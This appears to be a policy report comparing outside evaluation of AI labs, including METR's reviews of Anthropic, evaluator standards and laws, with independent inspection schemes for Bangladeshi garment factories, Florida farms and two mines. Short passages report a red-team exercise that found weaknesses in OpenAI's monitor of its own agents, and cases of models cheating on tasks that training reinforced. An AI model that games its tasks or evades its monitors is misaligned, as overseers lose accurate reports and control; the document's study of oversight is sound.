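METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, makes it possible to measure some delays. The starting points in this table differ because the companies and METR haven't published the same dates for every review. All dates are in 2026.

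| METR's publication | Start of the count | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February, METR receives the draft | 12 March | 29 |
| Review of the February risk report's section on automated research | 6 March, METR receives supporting material | 8 May | 63 |
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 March, assessment period ends | 19 May | 64 |
| Review of the August risk report's section on misalignment | 14 August, Anthropic publishes its report | 20 October | 67 |
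| Review of the August risk report's section on automated research | 14 August, Anthropic publishes its report | 5 November | 83 |
| The same review | 15 July, date of the models it covers | 5 November | 113 |

The count for the May review makes it look more prompt than it was. Anthropic's report dates from February, so the public waited at least 69 days for an outside opinion on it.

Models changed faster than this. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and one of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, both before its verdict on the models of 15 July. The May review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR had to point out that it didn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. If METR is right that progress has been about 1.9 times its earlier speed, 113 days now bring as much change as about seven months used to.

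Even these figures may understate the delay that matters, since a lab can use a new model for its own research well before selling it. Brinsa thinks one of the most useful dates in METR's November assessment is the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, because anyone who watches only public launches misses the period when the lab is already using the model to help build its successor.

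Anthropic's right to check the text caused only a small part of the wait. Eight of the 29 days in the March review and 11 of the 63 in the May review came after METR submitted its text for approval. METR published its November assessment, which had by far the heaviest redactions, just a week after its work at Anthropic ended, although the two sides may have discussed the cuts earlier. METR spent most of the time reading, asking questions and waiting for answers. Labs could shorten reviews by answering faster, and evaluators could do so by having more staff, but a thorough review will probably always take weeks.

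Waiting also gave METR better evidence. In March, it said it would have been less confident that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

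METR was right to use evidence from the weeks after Opus 4.6's release, but nobody had that evidence on the day of release. A decision to release a model can't be justified by the model's later causing no harm. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the evidence from those weeks would have been the damage it caused. An evaluator who publishes after a release should therefore give two verdicts, one based on what the lab could have known when it decided and one based on what everyone knows now. The executive summary of METR's May review nearly does this.

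### Delays that fix something

Evaluators should delay publishing some findings. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. If they had immediately published a working method of avoiding the monitor, someone could have used it before OpenAI fixed the system. A model trained on text that included the method might also have learned it.

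A delay of this kind has a natural end, because the lab either fixes the weakness or decides not to. The case for secrecy gets much weaker once the fix works. The evaluator can then describe the weakness, say how long it existed and check whether the fix holds.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. Disclosing the gap led the company to rate one category of chemical and biological risk worse in retrospect. Announcing it while it was still open would have shown people with bad intentions where to try. To judge the timing of the disclosure, a reader needs to know when Anthropic noticed the gap and when it closed it. Keeping quiet between those dates helped protect the public, but any further wait for the next scheduled report mainly suited Anthropic.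 That wait can be long when a report covers six months, as this one did.

The sentence about a factor of two was different, since there was nothing to repair. Anthropic knew in August that its research might already be going twice as fast, and the public learned this 83 days later. In between, Amodei called for a slowdown, several labs promised to admit evaluators, and governments discussed what to do about AI that speeds up its own development. METR needed most of that time to reach its own estimate, but Anthropic could have published its doubt in August because it had already written it down.

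## Inspection schemes the inspected firm does not control

In a few schemes, the inspected firm makes almost none of the decisions that could soften a report. The largest began in Bangladesh in May 2013, three weeks after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed. Two successive boards have run it, and the second includes factory owners.

### A contract between brands and unions

The Bangladesh Accord was a five-year contract. According to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, its first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 the number of brands had reached 220. Factory owners didn't sign, but they had to admit the inspectors because their customers had promised the unions that they would require it.

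The contract, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), put a steering committee in charge. Unions and brands had up to three seats each, and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, provided a neutral chair. The committee hired and paid a chief safety inspector, who couldn't also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The inspector chose the engineers, and the committee could not interfere with the inspector's work, including decisions about when to inspect and publish, unless there was clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. A brand could submit its own inspections for the inspector's approval, but the scheme's engineers still had to visit the factory at least once.

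The inspector had two weeks to send a report to the factory, the workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it with any repair plan. Repairs had deadlines. If a factory refused to take part or to make the repairs, its customers had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

Ordinary social audits carry a similar threat, and at the pen maker Ningbo Beifa it led managers to forge records. The Accord tried to make repairs a better choice than deception. Brands had to negotiate prices that let factories afford repairs, or help them find the money another way, and had to maintain orders from their main suppliers for at least two years where commercially viable. Workers kept their pay for up to six months if a factory closed for repairs, so they had less reason to stay quiet about safety problems. They could also complain to the inspector in confidence.

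The threat was also stronger because the brands made it together. Suppose a factory earns $1 million a year and needs $300,000 of repairs. A brand that buys a fifth of its output can threaten about $200,000 of that income, so over a single year, losing the brand costs the owner less than the repairs. If brands that buy four-fifths of the output leave together, the owner loses $800,000 and the repairs are cheaper.

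The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. This took control of the money away from the factories but left it with the brands, which had their own reason to prefer mild findings because they had promised to make repairs affordable. Unions held half the votes, which was the main protection against this conflict of interest. They could also take a brand to binding arbitration and enforce the award in the courts of the brand's home country.

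The two global federations did this twice in 2016, bringing cases against two global fashion brands, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). They alleged that the brands had not made factories fix hazards on time or ensured that the factories had the money to do so. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, according to *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* by IndustriALL, one of the federations. IndustriALL announced that one of the brands would pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work in supply chains.

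That comes to about $13,000 per factory, which wouldn't buy much structural work. The cases probably mattered more as a warning to the other brands. The settlement terms keep the brand's name secret. The public could read about safety problems at a factory, such as a blocked staircase, but the Accord never disclosed which brands bought from which factory.

### Repairs and their cost

In the first round, engineers inspected 1,106 factories and found about 80,000 hazards, according to a timeline from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That is more than 70 per factory, even though many large buyers in the industry had been monitoring their suppliers for years.

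In late 2017, more than 100 engineers were making up to 500 follow-up visits a month, so each factory had one every three or four months (FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*). By then factories had fixed, or at least reported fixing, 81% of the hazards from the first inspections, up from 77% in the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017) that May. But only 107 factories had finished all of those repairs, more than four years after the contract promised deadlines.

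The RMG Sustainability Council now carries out the inspections, and its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives the most recent count. At the end of June 2026 the programme covered 1,773 factories. Inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards and verified the repair of 81% of them. The 2017 figure was also 81%, but it included repairs that only the factory had vouched for. Inspectors found nearly two-fifths of the hazards on follow-up visits. Presumably some of these had developed after the first inspection and others had been missed, and a scheme that visited each factory once would not have recorded any of them.

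About 30,000 hazards still lack a verified repair. Factories have reported that the work on about a third of these is ready for checking. The council publishes the factories' reports and its own verification separately, so readers can compare them.

Repair counts can't show what factories would have done without the Accord. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses national labour surveys to compare garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries where pay and conditions had followed the same trends before 2013. After Rana Plaza, working conditions in garment factories improved by 0.45 standard deviations more than in the comparison group. This estimate combines the Accord's effect with those of other changes, including a higher minimum wage and buyers' new wariness of subcontractors, so the Accord's share is unknown.

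In the same comparison, women's wages rose at first, but by 2016 they were 20–25% lower than they would otherwise have been, and women were working about three hours more per week. Factories had paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pushed for lower prices, and the three economists think better conditions may have come at the expense of women's pay. If so, the clause about affordable repairs worked less well than the clause about losing customers. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, also objects to the Accord's costs and attributes 156 factory closures to violations of its standards.

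### The brands' own scheme

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord. They objected to the unions' role and to binding arbitration, according to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. They instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had neither. The coalition grew to 29 companies, among them Walmart, Gap and Target, and covered 600 to 700 factories.

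A factory that failed to comply with any of the Alliance's programmes lost all 29 customers at once, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories over five and a half years. In its final report, the Alliance said that 93% of repairs were complete and that 428 factories had finished all the material items in their original plans (summarised in Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete*).

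The Alliance's 93% is higher than the Accord's 81%, but it dates from a year later and may leave out the factories that did worst. RMG Bangladesh's *Alliance announces end of its tenure* gives 654 active factories at the end. If the suspended factories were also counted, and each had as many hazards as the rest and had fixed half of them, the rate would be about 84%. The Accord's figures may have a similar bias, since it also dropped factories. The numbers do support the conclusion that a company-led scheme can get a large amount of dangerous equipment replaced.

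Boudreau's own study is a rare experiment on this kind of enforcement. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but few obeyed. The Alliance planned to enforce the law in stages, so Boudreau randomly chose which factories would go first. Over six months, 41 factories received some training and close monitoring of their committees, while another 43 waited for enforcement to begin.

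Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations and an index of physical safety and awareness by 0.16. The share of workers going to the factory clinic fell by about 15%. A few months after the close monitoring stopped, the factories were still complying better, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. Badly managed factories hadn't improved at all. The Alliance helped pay for the study, but no sponsor had the right to review the paper beforehand or to veto it.

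All 84 factories already faced suspension if they defied the Alliance, so the experiment measures the effect of closer monitoring, not of the threat of suspension. For the effect of such threats, Boudreau cites a study of Gap's suppliers by Amengual and Distelhorst, which is the most direct evidence on any single feature of these schemes. It found that a failing audit grade improved compliance when Gap combined it with the prospect of fewer orders.

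The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as its members had agreed at the start. Twenty-two of the 29 members joined a successor, Nirapon, and the other seven were free to make their own arrangements.

### Factory owners join the board

The Accord's first five years also ended in 2018, and the unions and brands wanted to continue. Factory owners who had lost customers went to court, and the Bangladeshi government, which the brands' contract did not bind, threatened to shut the programme down. In May 2019 the steering committee agreed to hand the Accord's work in Bangladesh to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over the staff and inspections on 1 June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of the seats on the council's board.

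In *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), three labour groups that witnessed the original Accord argue that this has weakened the inspections. The groups (Clean Clothes Campaign, Worker Rights Consortium and Maquila Solidarity Network) want the owners off the board, so they aren't neutral, but they worked largely from the council's own records and from trade data.

The council ended business with 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. The critics blame the decline on new rules that give extra time to factories that have shown "willingness/cooperativeness" or corrected 90% of their original hazards. The remaining 10% can include a missing fire alarm system. The count could also have fallen because fewer factories deserved to be cut off, since the worst had presumably left or improved by then.

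The shipping records are harder to explain that way. Of 57 factories the council had terminated, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and 13 of them were shipping to brands that had signed the Accord. The owners' associations had promised to withdraw a customs permit from each terminated factory within four weeks, but in the period with complete data they took more than 13 months on average. When they missed the deadline, brands were supposed to stop buying from every factory with the same owner, but the council never imposed this penalty. The brands share the blame because nobody forced them to keep buying.

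The other main complaint is about boilers. The 2013 contract left them out, and the council began a boiler programme in December 2020. Four years later it still hadn't completed the required inspections at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. In January 2025 a boiler exploded at HDF Apparels, a factory the council covered, and injured at least 30 people. The council had never reported a boiler inspection there. The critics concede that the delay started before the handover, when the Accord's committee had no factory owners on it but its brand members didn't want to antagonise them.

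BGMEA, the main owners' association, replied that the council gives brands, manufacturers and unions an equal voice and maintains the Accord's level of transparency. The transparency claim has some merit, because critics could count terminations and uninspected boilers only because the council publishes its factory list, its progress and its board minutes. Publication continued after the change of control, which let outsiders see that enforcement was weakening.

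The council has since caught up on boiler inspections. By June 2026 it had inspected boilers at 1,302 of the 1,387 factories that have them. It found critical defects in 641 of the 3,128 boilers it examined, about one in five, which makes the years of delay look worse.

Factory owners and inspectors now disagree over which complaints workers can make. The council planned to let workers report problems other than safety from 16 November 2025. A week before that date, BGMEA told its members not to answer any requests about such complaints, The Financial Express (2025) reported. According to International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh*, the expansion was on hold by 4 February 2026, pending a slower rollout approved by the board, on which the owners sit.

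Control over the brands has lasted better. In 2021, before any successor to the Accord had been signed, the global unions gave notice that they would leave the council (Just Style). Brands then signed a successor, the International Accord, which also covers Pakistan. It had 300 brands by September 2026 (International Accord's *RSC*).

### Farmworkers who report on their own farms

The Fair Food Program, which started with tomato growers in Florida, relies less on visits. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, had signed contracts with 14 large food buyers by the time of the Fair Food Program (2018) update. These buyers purchase the covered produce only from farms that meet a code of conduct, and they pay a small premium, known as a penny per pound, that growers pass on in workers' wages. A farm that the programme suspends can't sell to any of these buyers until it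 complies.

A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, audits the farms and investigates complaints. Workers can complain by phone at any hour, so even a supervisor who is ready for an audit can't prepare for a call. The programme also teaches workers what the code contains, since they can't report a violation they don't recognise.

Workers complain only if they feel safe doing so. In the season covered by FreshFruitPortal's *U.S.: Fair Food Program releases 2017 annual report*, auditors found no evidence of retaliation or threats of it on nearly 85% of farms. They did find some on the rest, roughly one farm in seven, even though growers could lose their biggest customers for retaliating.

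Up to that point the programme had suspended seven growers. Four asked to return and did so after meeting the code. Compliance had slipped in the fifth season but then recovered to its highest scores yet in nearly every area. According to the Fair Food Program (2024) report, newly joined farms typically improve greatly in the first few years, and most minor violations are prevented after five or six.

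Almost all of these figures come from the programme itself, which scores the farms and publishes the scores. There is no backcheck like the one in Gujarat. It is somewhat reassuring that the programme has reported a bad season and continuing retaliation.

Opposition has come mainly from companies that would have to sign. Publix, a Florida supermarket chain, has long refused to sign, arguing that wages are a matter between growers and their workers. Much of the produce industry prefers its own Ethical Charter Implementation Program, which Perishable News' *Second Annual ECIP Report Demonstrates Rapid Growth Across Produce Industry* (2026) describes as a "non-audit approach" to improving growers' labour management. More than 1,700 growers have joined its platform. Enrolment is a poor measure of either programme's success, because growers will join more readily if they have less to lose.

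### Two mines and two committees

Removing a company's control over an impact assessment is harder than removing its control over a factory inspection, because an assessment usually involves only one site, one company and one study. In two cases, a committee ran the study rather than the company.

The Panguna copper and gold mine on Bougainville, Papua New Guinea, stopped work in 1989 when civil war broke out. It left almost a billion tonnes of waste, and more than 25,000 people live around and downstream of the mine. Rio Tinto, whose subsidiary had run the mine, agreed in 2021 to fund an assessment after local people brought a human rights complaint, according to RNZ (2024). Lawyers from the Human Rights Law Centre in Australia represented the 156 complainants, and an Australian government office that handles such complaints ran months of talks between the two sides.

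Rio Tinto paid for the assessment, but an oversight committee appointed the assessor, the engineering consultancy Tetra Tech Coffey (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Papua New Guinea* (2024)). Rio Tinto sat on the committee with community members, landowners, officials from Papua New Guinea and Bougainville, and the complainants' lawyers.

The committee warned people of the most visible dangers in an early study, released before the formal assessment began (Human Rights Law Centre's *Early environmental report on Rio Tinto's former Panguna mine highlights clear risks*). The consultants started the main work in December 2022 and took comments from the affected communities before they finished. The committee published the report in December 2024, about six months later than planned. It described a collapsing pit and decaying structures that could kill people nearby, along with contaminated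 soil, food gardens and rivers. Rio Tinto said it recognised the gravity of the impacts and accepted the findings.

*Panguna Mine Legacy Impact Assessment report released* (Coutinho, 2024) explains that the study covered impacts since the mine closed. This is a significant limit because it leaves out what happened while the mine was making money. Possible effects on health also need further study.

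Nothing obliged Rio Tinto to pay for repairs. It signed a memorandum with the Bougainville government and the mine's former operator in November 2024, and the three met in March 2025 to plan how to provide remedies. A year after publication, residents were still asking for money to deal with the life-threatening risks, according to *Rio Tinto urged to accelerate action on remediation of Panguna mine disaster* (Torre, 2025).

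In 2008 a group of shareholders in the Canadian company Goldcorp asked for an independent human rights impact assessment of its Marlin gold mine in Guatemala, after a series of allegations about the mine. The committee that ran the assessment had one seat each for the company, socially responsible investors and a Guatemalan representative (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Request for Proposal (RFP)*). It hired a Vancouver consultancy, On Common Ground Consultants, whose *Human Rights Assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine* (2010) came out in full, with its appendices, in English and Spanish.

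Full publication didn't win over the study's opponents. Before the work began, they had called it pre-determined and complained that nobody had consulted the communities around the mine. Rights Action (2010), a campaign group, argued that if Goldcorp had one of the three seats, the affected communities should at least have chosen who held the second, and the third should have gone to a neutral party instead of the investors. It also asked why Goldcorp was examining only one of its disputed mines.

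The fear of a whitewash was exaggerated. The consultants reported infringements of rights and failures by the company, and even Mines and Communities' *Goldcorp fights off calls for indigenous consent* (2010), which is hostile to the mine, called the report partially damning. But when the mine closed in 2017, Goldcorp had carried out only 24 of the report's 42 recommendations on closure, according to civil society groups cited by CNCA (2023), a Canadian coalition that campaigns for binding rules.

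A seat for residents probably helps explain why Panguna's communities used their report while many of Marlin's opponents rejected the one on that mine. But Panguna's residents had also asked for the study themselves, and their mine had been shut for more than 30 years. Marlin was still producing gold, and some people around it wanted it closed, a dispute that an assessment was not going to settle.

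### Which features did the work

| | Accord (2013–20) | Alliance | Fair Food Program | Panguna | Marlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Brands and unions | Brands | Farmworkers' coalition, through contracts with buyers | Residents, landowners, governments, lawyers, Rio Tinto | Goldcorp, investors, one Guatemalan |
| What came out | Each factory's report and repair plan | Progress reports | Compliance and complaint data by season | Full report | Full report |
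| Cost of ignoring the findings | Loss of all signatory brands | Loss of all 29 brands | Loss of all participating buyers | None set in advance | None set in advance |
| Who could enforce it | Unions, by arbitration | The brands themselves | The coalition, under its contracts | Nobody | Nobody |

The three schemes with a record of getting hazards or abuses fixed all threatened the inspected firm with losing many customers at once. The two mine assessments had no such penalty, and their reports were frank and complete, but follow-up was slow or partial. This contrast, together with the study of Gap's suppliers, makes the threat of losing many customers at once the best-supported feature in the table. All three schemes also inspected firms repeatedly, but nobody has separated the effect of repeated inspection from that of the penalty.

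Nobody has tested union seats, binding arbitration or published factory reports in isolation either. The Alliance's record suggests that the first two aren't necessary for repairs. But the Alliance worked in the same country and years as the Accord, coordinated with it and was judged against it, so it may have done better than a company-led scheme with no rival would have. The 2020 handover is closer to a test of the board's effect, because the staff and many of the factories stayed the same while the board changed. Enforcement then became milder, as one would expect, but the pandemic and several years of earlier repairs make it hard to tell how much of the change was due to the new board.

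Few companies accepted these schemes, though they were well designed, until public pressure made refusing expensive. Unions and campaigners had proposed a binding agreement similar to the Accord before the Rana Plaza collapse. Gap contributed to the text during 2011 but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. Seven months later, 40 brands signed the Accord because of public outrage over the collapse. The Fair Food contracts also resulted from years of pressure, including a boycott of Taco Bell from 2001 to 2005.

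The unions brought their arbitration cases three years after the collapse, when few shoppers were still thinking about it, but the brands had to answer because they had signed contracts. A voluntary promise made in the same month as the contracts would have been much easier to drop.

Customers would probably have less leverage over AI labs than clothing brands have over garment factories. A brand that drops one of Bangladesh's many factories can usually find another that makes the same shirt. Large customers of frontier models, such as banks and government departments, could agree to buy only from labs that accept outside inspection, but they have only a handful of suppliers to choose from, and dropping one might mean giving up the best model for the job. Their threat to drop a lab would be most believable when at least one leading lab had accepted inspection.

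## Contract terms, standards and laws for AI evaluators

Outside evaluations of AI labs' models are governed by voluntary standards, public promises, private contracts and a few laws. Most of these let the lab choose its evaluator. AI labs have no equivalent of the contract that let unions take clothing brands to arbitration over Bangladeshi factories.

### AEF-1

Evaluators wrote the most detailed standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, issued AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI were among the Forum's eight founding members. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

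An evaluator applies AEF-1 to one evaluation at a time and can publish the completed checklist with the report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1's conditions on access, resources and autonomy, and Bak-Coleman quotes those on control and conflicts of interest.

| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | Client decision it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Control (clause 2.2) | The lab had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Who does the work and who pays |
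| Conflicts of interest (clause 2.4) | The evaluator disclosed potential conflicts, including equity stakes and staff who currently work for the lab or a direct competitor | Who does the work and who pays |
| Technical access | At least the freedom to put any query to the model, and ideally a view of its internals | What evidence the evaluator sees |
| Computing power | Enough for repeated and exploratory tests | What evidence the evaluator sees |
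| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | When each step happens |
| Autonomy | The evaluator controlled scope, methods and the presentation of results | What the evaluator examines, and what becomes public |

None of these conditions covers what the lab does with the findings.

The autonomy condition is hard to check from outside. MINT Research reports that when METR's investigators looked into the Hugging Face break-in, they agreed a scope with OpenAI that left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. In an account published the same day as theirs, OpenAI disclosed that complex cheating had increased during one training run and that training had then reinforced it. The investigators may have been glad to drop a subject they couldn't cover in six days, or they may have given it up to get access, and a checklist entry would look the same in both cases.

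Bak-Coleman thinks the clauses on conflicts of interest have obvious holes. He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The sister then offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating her company. No question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this. Among his milder, real examples is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. His old job doesn't appear in that report's checklist. Clause 2.2 also covers control only by the lab under evaluation, so a rival lab could control the evaluator as long as the evaluator disclosed the rival's stake.

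Longer look-back periods and a rule on competitors would fix much of this. But better drafting can't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back, which comes from the lab's control of access. Adan and colleagues make the related point that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent. METR is in a similar position when it designs a study that only the lab's systems can support.

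The Forum names three of its founding members, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, as early adopters of AEF-1. Labs have not promised to follow the standard.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers evaluation methods but not who selects or pays evaluators. In it, OpenAI asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This request makes the test harsher, since a model given poor tools looks less capable than it is, so it is less worrying than a client prescribing methods would normally be. OpenAI also cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, where excluding successes that came from cheating cut the estimated length of task the model could complete from about 13 hours to about 6. Evaluators can therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's capabilities, and some of the lab's advice will be worth taking.

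### The Forum's five conditions

AEF-1 predates the labs' promises to let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first of those promises, and less than a week later the AI Evaluator Forum set out what it thought such work needed in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have signed the letter in a personal capacity, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

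The first condition is independence. Labs shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Ordinary fees are allowed. The Forum published this condition on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. Accenture's separate partnership to bring Claude to corporate customers would be enough to make it fail the condition.

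Under the second condition, each lab would host several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the lab's staff. Under the third, evaluators could speak directly to the lab's board and publish their findings and evidence. The lab would have a limited time to make redactions, and could make them only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report was much wider, although its stated reason, to avoid helping other developers, might well count as protecting intellectual property.

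The fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions. The Forum mentions lawsuits and lost funding. For evaluators that take no fee, losing access is a more serious threat. This kind of retaliation is also harder to prove, because a lab can always give another reason for not renewing the arrangement. The last condition would give evaluators the same access as the lab's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

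Transluce's chief executive and two senior staff signed the letter. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms at OpenAI that met some of the conditions but not the one on access. If the organisation that chairs the Forum couldn't get its own minimum, or chose not to insist on it, smaller evaluators probably won't get it either. Refusing the terms would have upheld the standard, but OpenAI's alignment tests would not have had this review.

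### "Frontier AI Auditing"

Brundage's January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has 48 authors, describes a whole profession rather than the terms of one evaluation. In it, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit can establish:

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges particular systems | Recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
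| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading labs |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These labels would help readers who hear only that "outside experts" tested a model. They don't fit every study neatly. For example, METR's November work at Anthropic used a great deal of non-public information, as AAL-2 requires, but it answered one question and didn't assess the company's risks as a whole.

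To keep auditors independent, the paper would require them to disclose their financial relationships, including shares in the labs. Anthropic's own test is stricter on this point, allowing no equity at all. The paper also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and for cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between labs and auditing. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment would have had to wait before taking it.

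The paper is less definite about payment, but Brundage has since suggested using pooled industry money, or a rule that companies "can pay but not select". Gujarat's pollution audits now work roughly the second way. Software assigns each plant an auditor, and the plant pays that auditor a fixed fee.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that a finding should lapse once the assumptions behind it are no longer true. This matters because a review can appear almost four months after the date of the models it covers. They want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. This proposal is the closest in the paper to the backchecks in Gujarat.

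### Promises and contracts

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, still described outside assessments as something for "appropriate contexts". A year later its members' chief executives were competing to promise more outside assessment.

Amodei's September proposal gave evaluators at Anthropic the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could redact sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that if a company reserves a right to redact in the first proposal, "you've already lost the game". His criticism goes too far, since METR published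 a conclusion Anthropic couldn't veto. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, made the stronger objection that redactions would be decided on political and commercial grounds.

Anthropic kept the promise quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff had company equipment and a workspace by mid-October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, confirms that they can publish without a veto. But Anthropic could also end the arrangement quickly, which is one of Gyges's objections to it.

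Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge worded that way would allow a lab to hire a consultancy it already does business with, give it a narrow task, and keep the report private. The Accord therefore addresses the first of the six decisions only slightly, by committing a lab to have some evaluator.

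Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, and would let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training is unusual because almost nothing else in this field addresses how a lab responds to a finding. The waiting period would give evaluators time to report before the lab's next step, if the law linked the wait to their report.

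A contract is more binding than a promise, but only the parties can enforce it, and the public sees few of its terms. An evaluator that sued a lab for withholding documents would be suing the organisation that decides whether it can do further evaluations. In Bangladesh, the unions could bring cases without risking their access to the factories, because that access didn't depend on the brands.

### A duty to be evaluated and a duty to disclose

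Some laws require an AI lab to tell the public whether outsiders were involved in its evaluations, while others require the lab to involve them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that there were none. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely and doesn't make outside evaluation compulsory either.

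Disclosure laws still create a public record that journalists and customers can compare across labs, and California can fine a large developer for a materially false statement about its risks. But these laws affect only what becomes public, and the disclosures reveal little about the quality of an evaluation. A lab can truthfully state that an outside group tested its model whether the group had six days or six months.

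The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Labs that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test these models and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time.

A lab needn't use outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the lab can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

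Both exceptions are sensible in principle, because repeating every test on a minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time, and a rule nobody could meet would fall into disuse. But the lab is the first to judge whether the new model resembles the old one, or whether no applicant was good enough, and the AI Office has to notice if the lab's argument is weak. Much therefore depends on what counts as qualified and independent. The AI Office held a workshop on this question, which led to the European Commission's report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

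The AI Act also gives the Commission a stronger power: it may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and require the developer to give them access. The Commission, rather than the lab, then chooses the evaluator and decides what the evaluator needs to see. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. This power is for investigating compliance or serious risks, so it is a backstop to routine evaluations.

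| Rule | Must outsiders evaluate? | What must the lab disclose? | Who chooses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | How far third parties were involved | The lab |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Much as in California | The lab |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | Reports to the AI Office; less to the public | The lab |
| EU AI Act, Commission's own evaluations | When the Commission decides | Whatever access the Commission requires | The Commission |
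| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2028) | Yes, every year | A summary of the audit | The lab |

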